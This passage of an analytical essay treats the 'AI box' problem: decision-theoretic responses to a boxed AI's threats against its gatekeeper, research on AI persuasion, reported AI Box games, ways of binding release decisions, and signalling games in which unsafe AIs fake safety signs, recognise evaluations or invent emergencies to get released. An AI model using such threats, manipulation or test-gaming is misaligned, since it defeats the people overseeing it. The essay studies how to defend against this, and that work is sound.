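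The gatekeeper could bind herself in advance, but Yudkowsky and Soares object that this takes foresight and often money. Followers of functional decision theory (FDT) act as they would have bound themselves to act, without needing to bind themselves first.

Abram Demski, who defends UDT, responded to Bomb by arguing that anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a reliable way of putting people into it, and that we should judge people by how they handle that whole arrangement. In Bomb's arrangement, someone who chooses left almost never faces a bomb. MacAskill had complained that choosing by one's prior beliefs would mean ordering an avocado sandwich after discovering that one prefers hummus. Demski replied that the best policy by those beliefs is to order whichever sandwich one turns out to like.

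*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, published in July 2026, compares the Bomb thought experiment to ransomware. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100. If the company refuses, it loses the data, but the extortionist has wasted a hack and attracted the police. Extortionists therefore attack only companies that look likely to pay. A company that never pays will very occasionally be attacked by mistake and lose its data, but the same policy protects it the rest of the time. The post says that "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy," and doesn't treat the word "rational" as settling which of them is right.

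Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, set out in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), gives a similar result without appealing to what one's decision procedure might have returned. McClennen's sophisticated chooser adopts only plans that she expects to want to carry out at each stage. His resolute chooser picks the best plan and carries it out, even when she could do better by departing from it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) applies this to contracts. One player plans either to comply or to exploit the other, who then decides whether to sign. If only an honest plan would get the signature, a resolute player plans to comply and later does, so both gain.

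The same paper finds that resoluteness may not be enough to secure full compliance. If the other side would sign despite some exploitation, the resolute player does at least as well by planning to exploit, so outside incentives may be necessary. Resoluteness therefore doesn't improve a poor plan. The gatekeeper's plan to refuse was good because this AI chooses whom to threaten, so if she is resolute, she keeps to it. If she had known that the AI threatens everyone, her best plan would have been to give in.

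### Assurances, threats and the toxin

It matters whether following through on a plan leaves you better off than if you had never made it. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a defence of FDT from July 2026, uses the case known as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which you are dying of thirst in the desert and a driver will take you to town only if she believes you will pay her when you get there. If you follow CDT, you won't pay, because once you are in town you no longer need the driver. A driver who can tell this will leave you to die. If you follow FDT, you will pay, so she will take you to town and you will live.

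Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, would also have the hitchhiker pay, but the reasoning does not extend to every plan. As MacIntosh (2013) summarizes it, the aim of rational choice is for one's life to go as well as possible, and the right way to deliberate is whichever way achieves this. Carrying out an intention is irrational if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it. Since it is rational to intend something only if one can expect that doing it will be rational, one shouldn't form such an intention.

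The hitchhiker passes this test because paying and living is better than dying, but the gatekeeper fails it. She will lose 2,000 if she acts on her intention, and if she had never formed it she would probably have given in and lost 890. By this test she should open the box, and couldn't rationally have intended to keep it shut. Gauthier had earlier argued that it could be rational both to intend nuclear retaliation and to carry it out, which would support her refusal. She could also pass the 1994 test if she applied it to her whole policy before the conversation, when she expected refusal to save her about 600. The answer depends on whether she tests the intention when she forms it or when she has to act on it.

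The gatekeeper may not be able to form the intention at all. The philosopher Gregory Kavka raised this problem in 1983 with the toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A machine will read your intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, but you may not bind yourself with a side bet or have someone hypnotize you.

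You would gladly drink the toxin and be ill for a day to get a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. Since you know tonight that you will have no reason to drink, you can't expect to drink, and it is hard to see how you can sincerely intend to. Kavka concluded that a person can't form an intention just because having it would be rewarded.

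By Gauthier's test you should drink the toxin, since you will be ill but a million dollars richer than if you had never intended to drink it. Critics reply that an intention isn't a promise, so you don't owe it to anyone to carry it out. They also argue that it may be rational to intend something that would be irrational to do.

The gatekeeper faces a milder form of the toxin puzzle. The time to drink the toxin is certain to come, but she expects her policy to prevent most of the threats that would test it, and people find it easier to intend things they don't expect to have to do. Still, if she accepts Schwarz's argument and knows she will remember it when the AI threatens her, she should expect to give in, and an AI that can read her will expect that too.

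### Counting who does better

Both sides claim that their way of deciding brings better results, and both have figures to support the claim. If the AI correctly predicts nine times in ten whether someone will give in, refusers lose an average of 200 and people who give in lose 801, counting those who are never threatened. Among only the people who receive a threat, refusers lose an average of 2,000 and those who give in lose 890.

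A reader objected to Schwarz that the second comparison makes no sense with a perfect predictor, because nobody who would refuse ever receives a threat. Schwarz's examples assume a predictor who sometimes errs. Schwarz agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but preferred to test theories on a wide range of decision problems, however people came to face them. Another reader suggested that the person reading the blackmail letter might exist only in the blackmailer's calculations. Schwarz was sure of being real. A gatekeeper has less reason to be sure if the AI can simulate her, but not if it only guesses her behavior from a few typed pages.

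Someone who judges a policy by its results over a whole lifetime still has to know what kind of world she lives in. Yudkowsky and Soares ask which theory you would want a beloved daughter to follow, and answer FDT. MacAskill replies that the answer depends on the facts, since you would want her to follow any other theory in a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake. Schwarz makes the same point with Newcomb's Revenge, a game in which a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the demon expects you to take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. People who would take one box in the original leave this game with $1,000, while people who would take both leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think this game is less likely or less fair than the original.

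*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* answers with a matching game, Newcomb's Apology, with the rewards reversed. Anyone can invent a trickster who rewards followers of one theory, and someone else can invent another who rewards followers of its rivals, so the two cancel out. The post proposes judging theories by "fair" problems, in which everyone knows the setup and the predictor responds to what people do, not to the theory they follow. It says FDT often wins these. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, from August 2025, likewise attributes much of the dispute to misunderstandings of such problems. But one commenter on the 2026 post thought Newcomb's problem was unfair by another reasonable standard, because its predictor punishes people for choosing the act that causes the best result.

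Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Sjölander's measure compares how people would fare if each theory were imposed on a whole population, perhaps through education. If a laboratory trained all its gatekeepers to refuse, and the AIs formed their expectations afterwards, a measure like this would count the threats prevented in refusal's favor. Refusal would score lower if the AIs had formed their expectations from older records.

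The gatekeeper knows more about her world than someone comparing the two Newcomb games does. An AI that wants to get out has a reason to threaten people who will open the box, and no obvious reason to punish people for being the kind who won't. So when she chooses a policy, it is reasonable for her to count the threats she would never receive because of it. This doesn't prove she should still count them after she has received a threat.

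Schwarz also has an example in which followers of FDT seem to do worse even over a lifetime. Having children would make you miserable, but your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather exist and be miserable. So you follow FDT, have children, and end up more miserable than a follower of CDT would be. The example works because FDT takes account of everyone who follows it, not just your own disposition. A gatekeeper can avoid this complication by asking only how AIs would respond to her own policy.

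### How the AI made its forecast

MacAskill has a separate worry about whether FDT recommends refusal in the first place. A predictor can predict you without reproducing your reasoning. Suppose Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem, English people tend to take both, and the predictor looks only at nationality. A follower of FDT takes both boxes, because she disregards mere statistical correlations and this seems to be one. But one could gradually make the source of the correlation more complicated, until it became a predictor who models your decision. At some point a tiny change would have to reverse FDT's advice.

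MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about when two physical processes run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omit it whenever ours shows one. The two machines do different sums if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same sums in different notation if the foreign sign has the opposite meaning.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to avoid the question. It treats two processes as equivalent if someone can find and test a way of relabelling the inputs and outputs of one to get those of the other. A person starts with the choice CDT recommends, then looks for things in the world that match her own decision process in this way. She departs from CDT only if she expects to gain from using a match, allowing for the chance that it isn't real. She takes one box if the predictor simulates her, but usually both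 if the predictor is a shrewd human going on instinct. The advice still reverses when there is a match she can use.

On this view the gatekeeper needs to know how the AI predicted her choice, as well as how often it is right. She has a reason to refuse if it ran a good simulation of her reading the threat, but if it guessed from her age and profession, she should do what CDT recommends and open the box. After two hours of conversation, the AI's method probably falls somewhere between these, and she may be unable to tell where.

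### Separating the person from the act

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes an armed robber who breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and the robber sees that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, even though what the man does under its influence is not. Parfit calls this rational irrationality.

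MacAskill accepts the idea but dislikes the name, because only the act is irrational, and the disposition that produces it is rational to have. MacAskill would apply CDT to each separately, asking both which act is best and what kind of person it is best to be. Schwarz similarly asks which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent that is to do well over its lifetime. The best design might refuse blackmail, but Schwarz wouldn't conclude from this that refusing is rational.

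Schwarz also suggests how an agent could come to refuse without abandoning CDT. Donald has a secret, and Stormy threatens to reveal it. If Donald is so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than submit, refusing is his best act even under CDT, and Stormy has no reason to threaten him. The gatekeeper would refuse on these grounds if not yielding were worth more than 1,110 to her. Her pride would have to be very strong, because that is more than the entire expected loss from releasing the AI. She would also keep refusing an AI that threatened everybody, whether or not they would yield, while a follower of UDT would stop refusing because it deters nothing.

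A proposal from July 2026 keeps FDT's advice but gives up the claim that following it is always rational. It treats FDT as a theory of commitment. Everyone agrees that it can be good to commit before a threat arrives, so you might commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Refusing the AI then resembles staying loyal to your past self, and you can justify it without claiming that your choice changes what the AI predicted. Decision theory can still describe the rational choice, which may be to give in.

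In a 2017 exchange published by MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, a correspondent had already made a similar suggestion. The correspondent thought the problem was how people formalize problems with very good predictors, not their decision theories. FDT, on this view, might be a way to state such problems clearly, so that game theorists could then solve them by their usual methods.

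The general commitment is more like a resolution than a strict commitment, since nothing outside the gatekeeper stops her from giving in. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* doubted that people can do more than this. If you "pre-commit" to washing the dishes tomorrow, you will still have to decide tomorrow whether to wash them, and you can treat your earlier decision as only advice. Defenders of the commitment reading point out that people sometimes get up early just because they told themselves to, though that is much easier than accepting a loss of 2,000.

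### Rule worship

Utilitarians had a similar argument long before anyone wrote about boxed AIs. Rule utilitarians hold that an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally followed them. In 1956 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart asked why someone who cares about consequences should keep such a rule when she knows that breaking it would do more good, and he called keeping it "rule worship". MacAskill notes the resemblance to FDT. Brad Hooker, a rule-consequentialist, judges rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the rules. Yudkowsky and Soares often seem to judge acts indirectly in the same way.

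The parallel fails when one tries to improve the rule. A rule against lying gets better if it allows lies that save lives, and a rule utilitarian who keeps adding such exceptions may end up agreeing with Smart about every act. The gatekeeper can't improve her rule this way. If she adds "unless the AI has actually threatened something worse than its release", she commits to giving in to every such threat, and an AI that predicts this will make one. The rule protects her only because she would refuse even when she most wants an exception.

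The gatekeeper also can't keep one response for the AI's forecast and another for the real threat, because the forecast is about what she will do on reading this message, and she has now read it. But Smart's question still has some force, since her refusal after a mistaken forecast prevents no threat. Schwarz can accept everything in the last paragraph and still insist that she should give in.

### One gatekeeper, several verdicts

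Here is how each position judges the gatekeeper who has just read the threat.

| Position | Refusing now | The policy of refusing | The designer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act evaluation, with rational irrationality | Irrational | Worth adopting if it affects the forecast | Someone who will refuse |
| The 1994 test, applied when she acts | Irrational | She can't rationally intend it | A device that binds her |
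| Resolute choice | Rational | Rational | Someone who carries out her plans |
| FDT | Rational if the AI modelled her reasoning | Rational on the same condition | Someone who reasons this way |
| Valuing not yielding | Rational if worth more than 1,110 to her | Follows from her values | Someone with that much pride |
| Theory of commitment | Irrational, but she is committed | Worth committing to | Someone who can keep the commitment |

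They disagree most about the act, but their disagreement still matters to a laboratory choosing a gatekeeper. The laboratory can't hire just anyone who agrees that refusers do better. A candidate who accepts Schwarz's argument will agree and will sincerely recommend a policy of refusal, but she will still think it right to open the box once the AI has threatened her. If the AI can tell, it has good reason to threaten her. The laboratory needs someone who rejects the argument, doesn't care about it, or can't act on it.

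## How a gatekeeper's judgment changes during the conversation

The AI may also get out by convincing the gatekeeper that it is safe. In the example with two messages, ninety minutes of skilled conversation left her 95% sure that it was safe, although the evidence suggested it was dangerous.

Even a gatekeeper who follows causal decision theory (CDT) has to ask whether she will judge better at the end of the conversation than at the start, so this problem doesn't depend on any unusual decision theory.

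### Learning and manipulation

People usually have good reason to trust their later judgment, because they will know more by then. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen made this into a principle called Reflection: supposing you will be 95% sure of something tomorrow, you should be 95% sure of it today. David Christensen's counterexample is an imaginary drug, LSQ, that makes people confident they can fly. If you know you are about to take it, your later confidence is no evidence that you can fly.

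Before the conversation, the gatekeeper can ask how reliable her later confidence will be, as she would with a reading on an instrument. Suppose 60% of safe AIs and 40% of unsafe ones would leave her 95% sure that they were safe. Being 95% sure would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which should raise the probability of safety from 10% to only about 14%. Release requires a ratio above 90, so if safe AIs convince her 60% of the time, unsafe ones must convince her less than once in 150 conversations.

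An experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gives a rough idea of this ratio for a real AI. They paid people for correct answers to a quiz with two choices per question, while a partner in a chat window argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew that the partner might be an AI and might not be helpful. When it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, they chose the answer it argued for 88.6% of the time if that answer was right and 45.7% of the time if it was wrong. They were therefore only 1.9 times as likely to end up agreeing with Claude when it was right. With human partners, whom the researchers paid to be persuasive, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%, a ratio of 2.4. Claude was the better persuader, but agreeing with it was weaker evidence of having the right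 answer. (Some quiz takers would have chosen the same answers without a partner.)

The gatekeeper could also do this calculation at the end of the conversation, as act evaluation requires. But by then the AI will have been trying to influence her judgment, and it may have changed her view of how an unsafe AI would behave.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by how the influence works. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and offers relevant facts and sound reasons, which succeed only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Proof of manipulation would show that the gatekeeper could no longer rely on her own confidence, but it wouldn't show that the AI was dangerous, because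 a safe AI could also manipulate a stubborn gatekeeper into making the right decision.

Manipulation may feel just like learning to the gatekeeper, and she can't reassure herself by noting that only facts moved her. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), AI models talked to people about conspiracy theories they believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale when the AI could use evidence, but by only 3.8 when its instructions ruled out evidence and reasoned argument. So people respond to evidence, but they may not be able to tell whether it is true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on political persuasion in which false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their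 partner had lied or made things up.

The gatekeeper would do better to look for evidence that doesn't pass through the AI. She can check a claim by a method the AI doesn't control, show the AI's argument to a colleague who hasn't talked to the AI, or see whether the argument still convinces her a week later. These tests can also go wrong, since her colleague may be unable to follow a sound argument, but the AI has less influence over the results.

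### The games people have played

Yudkowsky's first two gatekeepers, Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July, both released the AI, though they stood to win $10 and $20 respectively by keeping it in. Yudkowsky made it a policy to play only against people who advocated boxing an AI and said they couldn't imagine one persuading them to let it out.

Other people then offered thousands of dollars to play. According to *Shut up and do the impossible!*, they seemed more curious than sincerely convinced that they could resist a superhuman AI, but the money was tempting. Yudkowsky checked that they could afford to lose, won the first game and lost the next two. He then stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

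*I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, by another LessWrong user, Tuxedage, describes two games from 2013. In one, Tuxedage was the gatekeeper, and the AI player conceded after 80 minutes. In the other, Tuxedage played the AI against SoundLogic, an experienced gatekeeper who had never lost. SoundLogic paid $20 to play and agreed to pay another $40 if the AI was released. The rules were stricter than Yudkowsky's and required the gatekeeper to read and consider what the AI wrote. SoundLogic first put the chance of releasing the AI at 1%, but did release it. The gatekeeper from an earlier game read the log and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules.

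Tuxedage then played the two highest bidders, who each paid $300 and would have owed another $750 for releasing the AI. Neither released it. Alexei held out for two and a half hours under a changed rule that let the gatekeeper decide the facts of the imaginary world. The other, who stayed anonymous, held out for five hours. They had put their chances of losing at 2% and under 1%, but both said afterwards that they had come close to losing. Tuxedage later reported another win, which made the record as the AI two wins and three losses.

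In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015), pinkgothic described winning as the AI despite having expected to lose. The gatekeeper had given the AI a 0% chance and intended to keep it in "by any means". The players published their log, although they had to reconstruct part of it from memory. More recently, in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch reported releasing the AI, played by a housemate, after about four hours. Neither game was played for money.

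The gatekeeper's later opinion matters as well as the result. When readers asked whether SoundLogic still endorsed the release, SoundLogic was unsure at first and later said no. SoundLogic described the decision as more like a phase that had lasted quite a while than purely a spur-of-the-moment choice. One would expect a temporary change of judgment to look like this to the person who had it. If the AI had been real, the gatekeeper would have changed her mind too late to prevent its release.

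### What the games can show

In these reports, gatekeepers released the AI in five of the six games with $40 or less at stake, but in only one of the five with hundreds or thousands of dollars at stake. This is consistent with people holding out when they have a reason to. But there are very few games, and the players chose to take part and to report them. Gatekeepers who win easily probably write about it less often. Several readers of Datawitch's report said they had won as gatekeeper, one of them "with ease".

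Sceptics argue that a player who wants to refuse can just type "no" until the time runs out. Two of Datawitch's readers backed this view by offering to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that they wouldn't release the AI. One of them thought that gatekeepers give in because they don't care enough about the outcome, or because they want others to take AI safety more seriously. Gatekeepers also know that no dangerous AI will escape.

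Secrecy makes these explanations hard to rule out. In *About the AI-Box experiment*, Timwi (2011) objected that the game shows only that a player can get someone to announce a release, perhaps by making threats outside the game. Yudkowsky's rules forbid such threats, and he has denied bribing anyone, but outsiders have to take the players' word for it. Publishing the logs would resolve some doubts, but it might change the game. Datawitch said things that wouldn't have come up without the expectation of privacy. One reader suggested having a trusted third party read the log and report only whether particular suspicions, such as bribery, are true.

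*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, a 2023 LessWrong post, compares gatekeepers with prison guards, who seldom choose to free their prisoners, even when the prisoners are cleverer. It suggests that people who enjoy unusual arguments about AI, and readily change their minds in response, are the wrong people to guard one. A reader replied that a guard who frees a prisoner will almost certainly suffer for it, and that most prisoners have little to offer in return. Still, the comparison suggests that results from LessWrong users may not apply to gatekeepers whom a laboratory has chosen for their stubbornness.

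The AI is trying to change what the gatekeeper wants, so her being able to type "no" doesn't settle whether she will, though the sceptics are clearly right about a player who still wants to refuse at the end. Her own forecast isn't much help either. Alexei concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate one's chances of being persuaded. SoundLogic and pinkgothic's gatekeeper both gave in to a human, though before their games both had thought that a real boxed AI would be more than twice as likely to persuade the average person as to persuade them.

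If a human playing the AI wins, that is some evidence that a more capable AI could win too, especially since it could have months instead of two hours, but a loss is little evidence of what such an AI could do.

### How far AI systems change people's minds

Experiments avoid the secrecy of the games and use far more people, but their participants haven't resolved to refuse anything. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first two, AI models moved people's agreement with a political position by about 14 points out of 100, compared with a neutral chat. The conversations typically took about 14 minutes. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid preparation, moved agreement by 8 points. Of the people who began by disagreeing with the AI's position, 48% ended up agreeing with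 it.

The 2,193 participants in Costello and colleagues' experiments began about 80% sure of their conspiracy theories. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation with the AI about the theory and by 1.4 points after one on an unrelated topic. Of those who had leaned towards believing the theory, 23% ended up leaning against it. In the first experiment, belief fell by about 8 points even among people who considered the theory very important to their worldview.

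The evidence on warnings is mixed. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Political views changed by an average of 8.4 points without this warning, and the warning reduced that change by 48%. Telling people which side the AI would take had no detectable further effect. Costello and colleagues told one group that the AI would try to change their minds, but belief still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 for people who hadn't been told. This experiment could reliably detect only large differences, but its results implied at most a 3% probability that disclosure had cut the effect by more than half.

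Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes. Whether an AI is safe is a factual question, and the AI can make any number of claims about it, so the conspiracy experiments may be the better guide to how a warning would affect a gatekeeper.

Releasing the AI is also an act, and changes in opinion are a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 people in Britain. Talking to an AI made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which suggests that a gatekeeper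 with some sympathy for the AI may be more likely to be persuaded to release it than one with none.

None of these experiments comes close to showing that an AI could take a typical gatekeeper from 10% to 91% confidence. Average shifts of 8 to 15 points are much too small, and signing a petition is a far less serious act than releasing a dangerous AI. Liu and colleagues' finding is probably the most relevant, because their quiz takers often followed bad advice even though it lost them money. But a gatekeeper might talk to a much more capable AI for far longer, and the averages include people who changed their minds completely. If many laboratories box many AIs, the most persuadable gatekeeper matters more than the average one.

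### Why a resolution is weaker than a commitment

Tuxedage advises gatekeepers to commit in advance to keeping the AI in the box, whatever happens. But this commitment exists only in the gatekeeper's mind, which the AI is trying to change, and most gatekeepers who lost had been sure they would refuse to release it.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster defines binding oneself as carrying out one decision now to make oneself more likely to carry out another later. He adds that this has to work by setting up a causal process in the outside world. For example, the ropes could still hold Ulysses (Odysseus) even if the Sirens' song changed what he wanted.

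In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling had described the advantages of such arrangements in bargaining. He argues that a person may gain power over an opponent by giving up the freedom to make concessions, for instance by sending an agent who can't change the instructions. Schelling later applied the idea to people who expect to disagree with their future selves. One of his examples is a clinic in Denver where people addicted to cocaine could write a confession and leave it with the staff, who would mail it if a random test found the drug. A doctor might address the letter to the medical licensing board. Patients were still free to take cocaine, but doing so would have far worse consequences.

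The gatekeeper has a simpler reason to side with her earlier self than Schelling's patients do. One could reasonably ask whether a patient's desire for cocaine or desire to quit should decide what the patient does. The gatekeeper wants to release the AI only if it is safe, and that doesn't change during the conversation. She prefers her earlier judgment because she formed it before the AI could influence her. She should give it less weight if she made her plan in a panic or knew much less about AI then.

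In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster warned that much of what people call self-binding, including many constitutions, is one group binding another. A laboratory that restricts its gatekeeper is doing the same. Its managers needn't be wiser than she is, but they must avoid talking to the AI, which could influence them too.

### Ways of binding the decision

Yudkowsky's rules exclude most such devices, so the games say little about how well they work.

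If a laboratory removes the release switch so that the gatekeeper can't free the AI, safe AIs stay in the box too. With the figures used so far, a laboratory with perfect judgment would gain an average of 0.1 × 100 = 10 by releasing only safe AIs, so that is the most it could lose by removing the switch. If its best test is the proof in the two-message example, it loses only 0.5. The loss would be much greater if a safe AI could prevent a catastrophe from outside the box. And if the managers can rebuild the switch, the AI still has a reason to try to reach them through the gatekeeper.

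**Requiring several people to agree.** Suppose a gatekeeper would release 90% of safe AIs and 30% of unsafe ones. Letting her decide alone is worth −261. Requiring five such people to agree is worth about +3.7 if their mistakes are independent, because they would release only 0.24% of unsafe AIs, though they would also refuse 41% of safe ones. With poorer judges, who each release 60% of safe AIs and 40% of unsafe ones, the laboratory needs twelve people to reach the required ratio of 90 between the two release rates, and together they would release only about one safe AI in 460.

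If a committee acts as gatekeeper, its members' mistakes probably won't be independent. An argument that fools one member may fool the rest, and members who have given in can pressure the others. Yudkowsky suggested testing committees in future games, including a version in which the AI talks to each member secretly, but left it to others to try.

Persuasion often wears off, so a delay before release would protect the gatekeeper, provided she stopped talking to the AI until the delay was over. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people from their political experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Stopping the conversation would also give the AI less time to persuade her. Alexei had to leave when the game with Tuxedage ended, and Tuxedage thought more time might have produced a win. These results don't show how much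 a day or a week would help, and people forget good reasons as well as bad ones.

A delay loses the most value when a safe AI's help is urgent. If its release is worth 100 today but only 50 after the delay, and an unsafe AI would do as much harm as before, the confidence needed for release rises from 91% to about 95%. An AI that wants to get out therefore has an incentive to invent an emergency.

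**Separating the person who talks from the one who decides.** A laboratory could let one person question the AI and give the decision to someone who never reads the conversation, much as Odysseus listened to the Sirens while a crew with wax in their ears steered the ship. The AI might persuade the first person to argue its case, but people are usually less persuasive than the AI. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiments, ordinary people shifted opinions by only 4.7 points, about a third of the AI's effect. The AI also did no better than coached elite debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Much of this protection would disappear if the first person could forward the AI's messages word for word.

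The person deciding will also know less. If the best evidence that an AI is safe comes from hours of detailed questioning, a short report may omit it, and she will refuse an AI that she would rightly have released after reading the whole conversation. She may learn what she needs by reading the conversation, but doing so will also give the AI a chance to persuade her.

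## What a release policy should say

A laboratory that can bind its gatekeeper to a rule still has to choose the rule. Under policy evaluation, the best rule is the one with the best expected results. That rule may allow some AIs to be released, so policy evaluation is not an argument for never opening the box, even though it has often favoured refusal in the examples so far.

### Three rules compared

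Suppose again that the AI is 10% likely to be safe, and that releasing it is worth 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it isn't. The laboratory could forbid release. It could let the gatekeeper talk to the AI and release it if she is convinced. Or it could write a test before anyone switches the AI on, and have her release the AI only if it passes. The percentages below are illustrative, since nobody knows these rates for a real AI.

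| Rule | Safe AIs released | Unsafe AIs released | Gain from safe AIs | Loss from unsafe AIs | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge in conversation | 95% | 40% | 9.5 | 360 | −350.5 |
| Test fixed in advance | 50% | 0.2% | 5 | 1.8 | +3.2 |

A gatekeeper who judges in conversation releases nearly every safe AI, but she does far worse than one who never opens the box. As before, releasing AIs does more good than harm only if she releases safe ones at more than 90 times the rate of unsafe ones. That ratio is less than 3 when she judges in conversation and 250 when she uses the test. The test therefore does better than either conversation or never opening the box, even though it keeps half of the safe AIs locked up.

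If a share u of unsafe AIs pass the test, it is worth

0.1 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.9 × u × 1,000 = 5 − 900u

This is positive only if u is below 5/900, or about 0.56%. A test that every safe AI passed could let through twice as many unsafe ones and still break even. The result also depends on what share of AIs the laboratory assumes are safe. If it thought only 1% were safe, the break-even rate would be about 0.05%, and never releasing would beat this test. If it thought half were safe, the break-even rate would be 5%, though judging in conversation would still lose 152.5 on average.

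Someone who judges the release as a single act would also reject the conversational rule if her judgment is sound. Being convinced should leave her only about 21% sure that this AI is safe, compared with about 96.5% if it passes the test.

Showing that a test is good enough would be hard. Even if the laboratory could try it on AIs that it knew to be unsafe, about 540 of them would have to fail, with none passing, before it could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.56% of such AIs would pass. The AIs tested would also have to be as good at cheating as the AI in the box. A laboratory that can't get this evidence may be right to adopt "never release", but its reason is that it has no adequate test, and it could later get one.

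The rule also has to specify how many times an AI may take the test. If attempts are independent, allowing two raises the value of the rule from 3.2 to 3.9, because more safe AIs pass. With five attempts the value falls to 0.7, and with six it is negative. By then nearly all the safe AIs have passed, and the extra attempts mostly let unsafe ones pass by chance.

### Signs that an unsafe AI can copy

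As with the faked proofs earlier, the pass rates may change once the AIs know what the test is for. Suppose researchers notice that safe AIs own up to their mistakes in half of all conversations and that unsafe ones hardly ever do. This is good evidence as long as nothing depends on it. Once owning up earns release, an unsafe AI has a reason to do it too. (It can even make a few mistakes for the purpose.)

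Economists call this a signalling game. The sender knows something the receiver doesn't, here whether the sender is safe, and chooses what to show. The receiver sees only the signal and decides how to respond. In equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy.

Suppose an unsafe AI can always fake the sign, but loses 20 units of utility by faking and gains 100 if released. If the gatekeeper releases every AI that shows the sign, all the unsafe ones will fake it. An AI showing it is then only about 5% likely to be safe, so she should refuse. But if she always refuses, no unsafe AI will fake the sign, so it becomes perfect evidence of safety and she should release. In equilibrium, unsafe AIs fake the sign in 0.56% of conversations, which is the break-even rate for her, and she releases one in five of the AIs that show it. An unsafe AI that fakes the sign then gains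 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average, which equals what it loses by faking. The gatekeeper's average gain from releasing is zero, so she does no better than if she never released an AI.

An act evaluator who reasons about the equilibrium can see, without policy evaluation, that a sign loses its value when everyone knows she rewards it. But policy evaluation lets her do slightly better. Suppose the laboratory installs a device that releases 19% of the AIs that show the sign, chosen at random, and the AIs know this. An unsafe AI that fakes the sign now gains 19 on average but gives up 20, so unsafe AIs stop faking, and the rule is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 × 0.19 = 0.95. However, 81% of the AIs that show the sign stay in the box, although they are certainly safe. Under act evaluation she would override the device and let them all out, and if the AIs expected that, the unsafe ones would start faking again.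 A policy of refusing threats presents her with the same difficulty.

The laboratory can gain more by penalizing failure. Suppose one fake in 20 gets past the test. If every unsafe AI tries, the laboratory loses 45 from them and gains only 5 from the safe ones. Now suppose the laboratory lets an AI decline the test but resets any AI that takes it and fails. An unsafe AI that values release at 100 and the rest of the conversation at 10 would expect to gain 0.05 × 100 = 5 by trying, so it declines, and the laboratory keeps the full gain of 5 from the safe ones. An unsafe AI would still try if it had nothing to lose or was too confident of passing.

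It would be better still to use evidence that an unsafe AI couldn't produce. Behavioural tests fall short of this, because an AI that recognizes a test has to behave well only until it ends. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the Claude developer's framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. A laboratory can make its test harder to recognize by announcing that release depends on one but keeping the contents secret, though outsiders will then find it harder to check the test's quality.

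### Using the AI without releasing it

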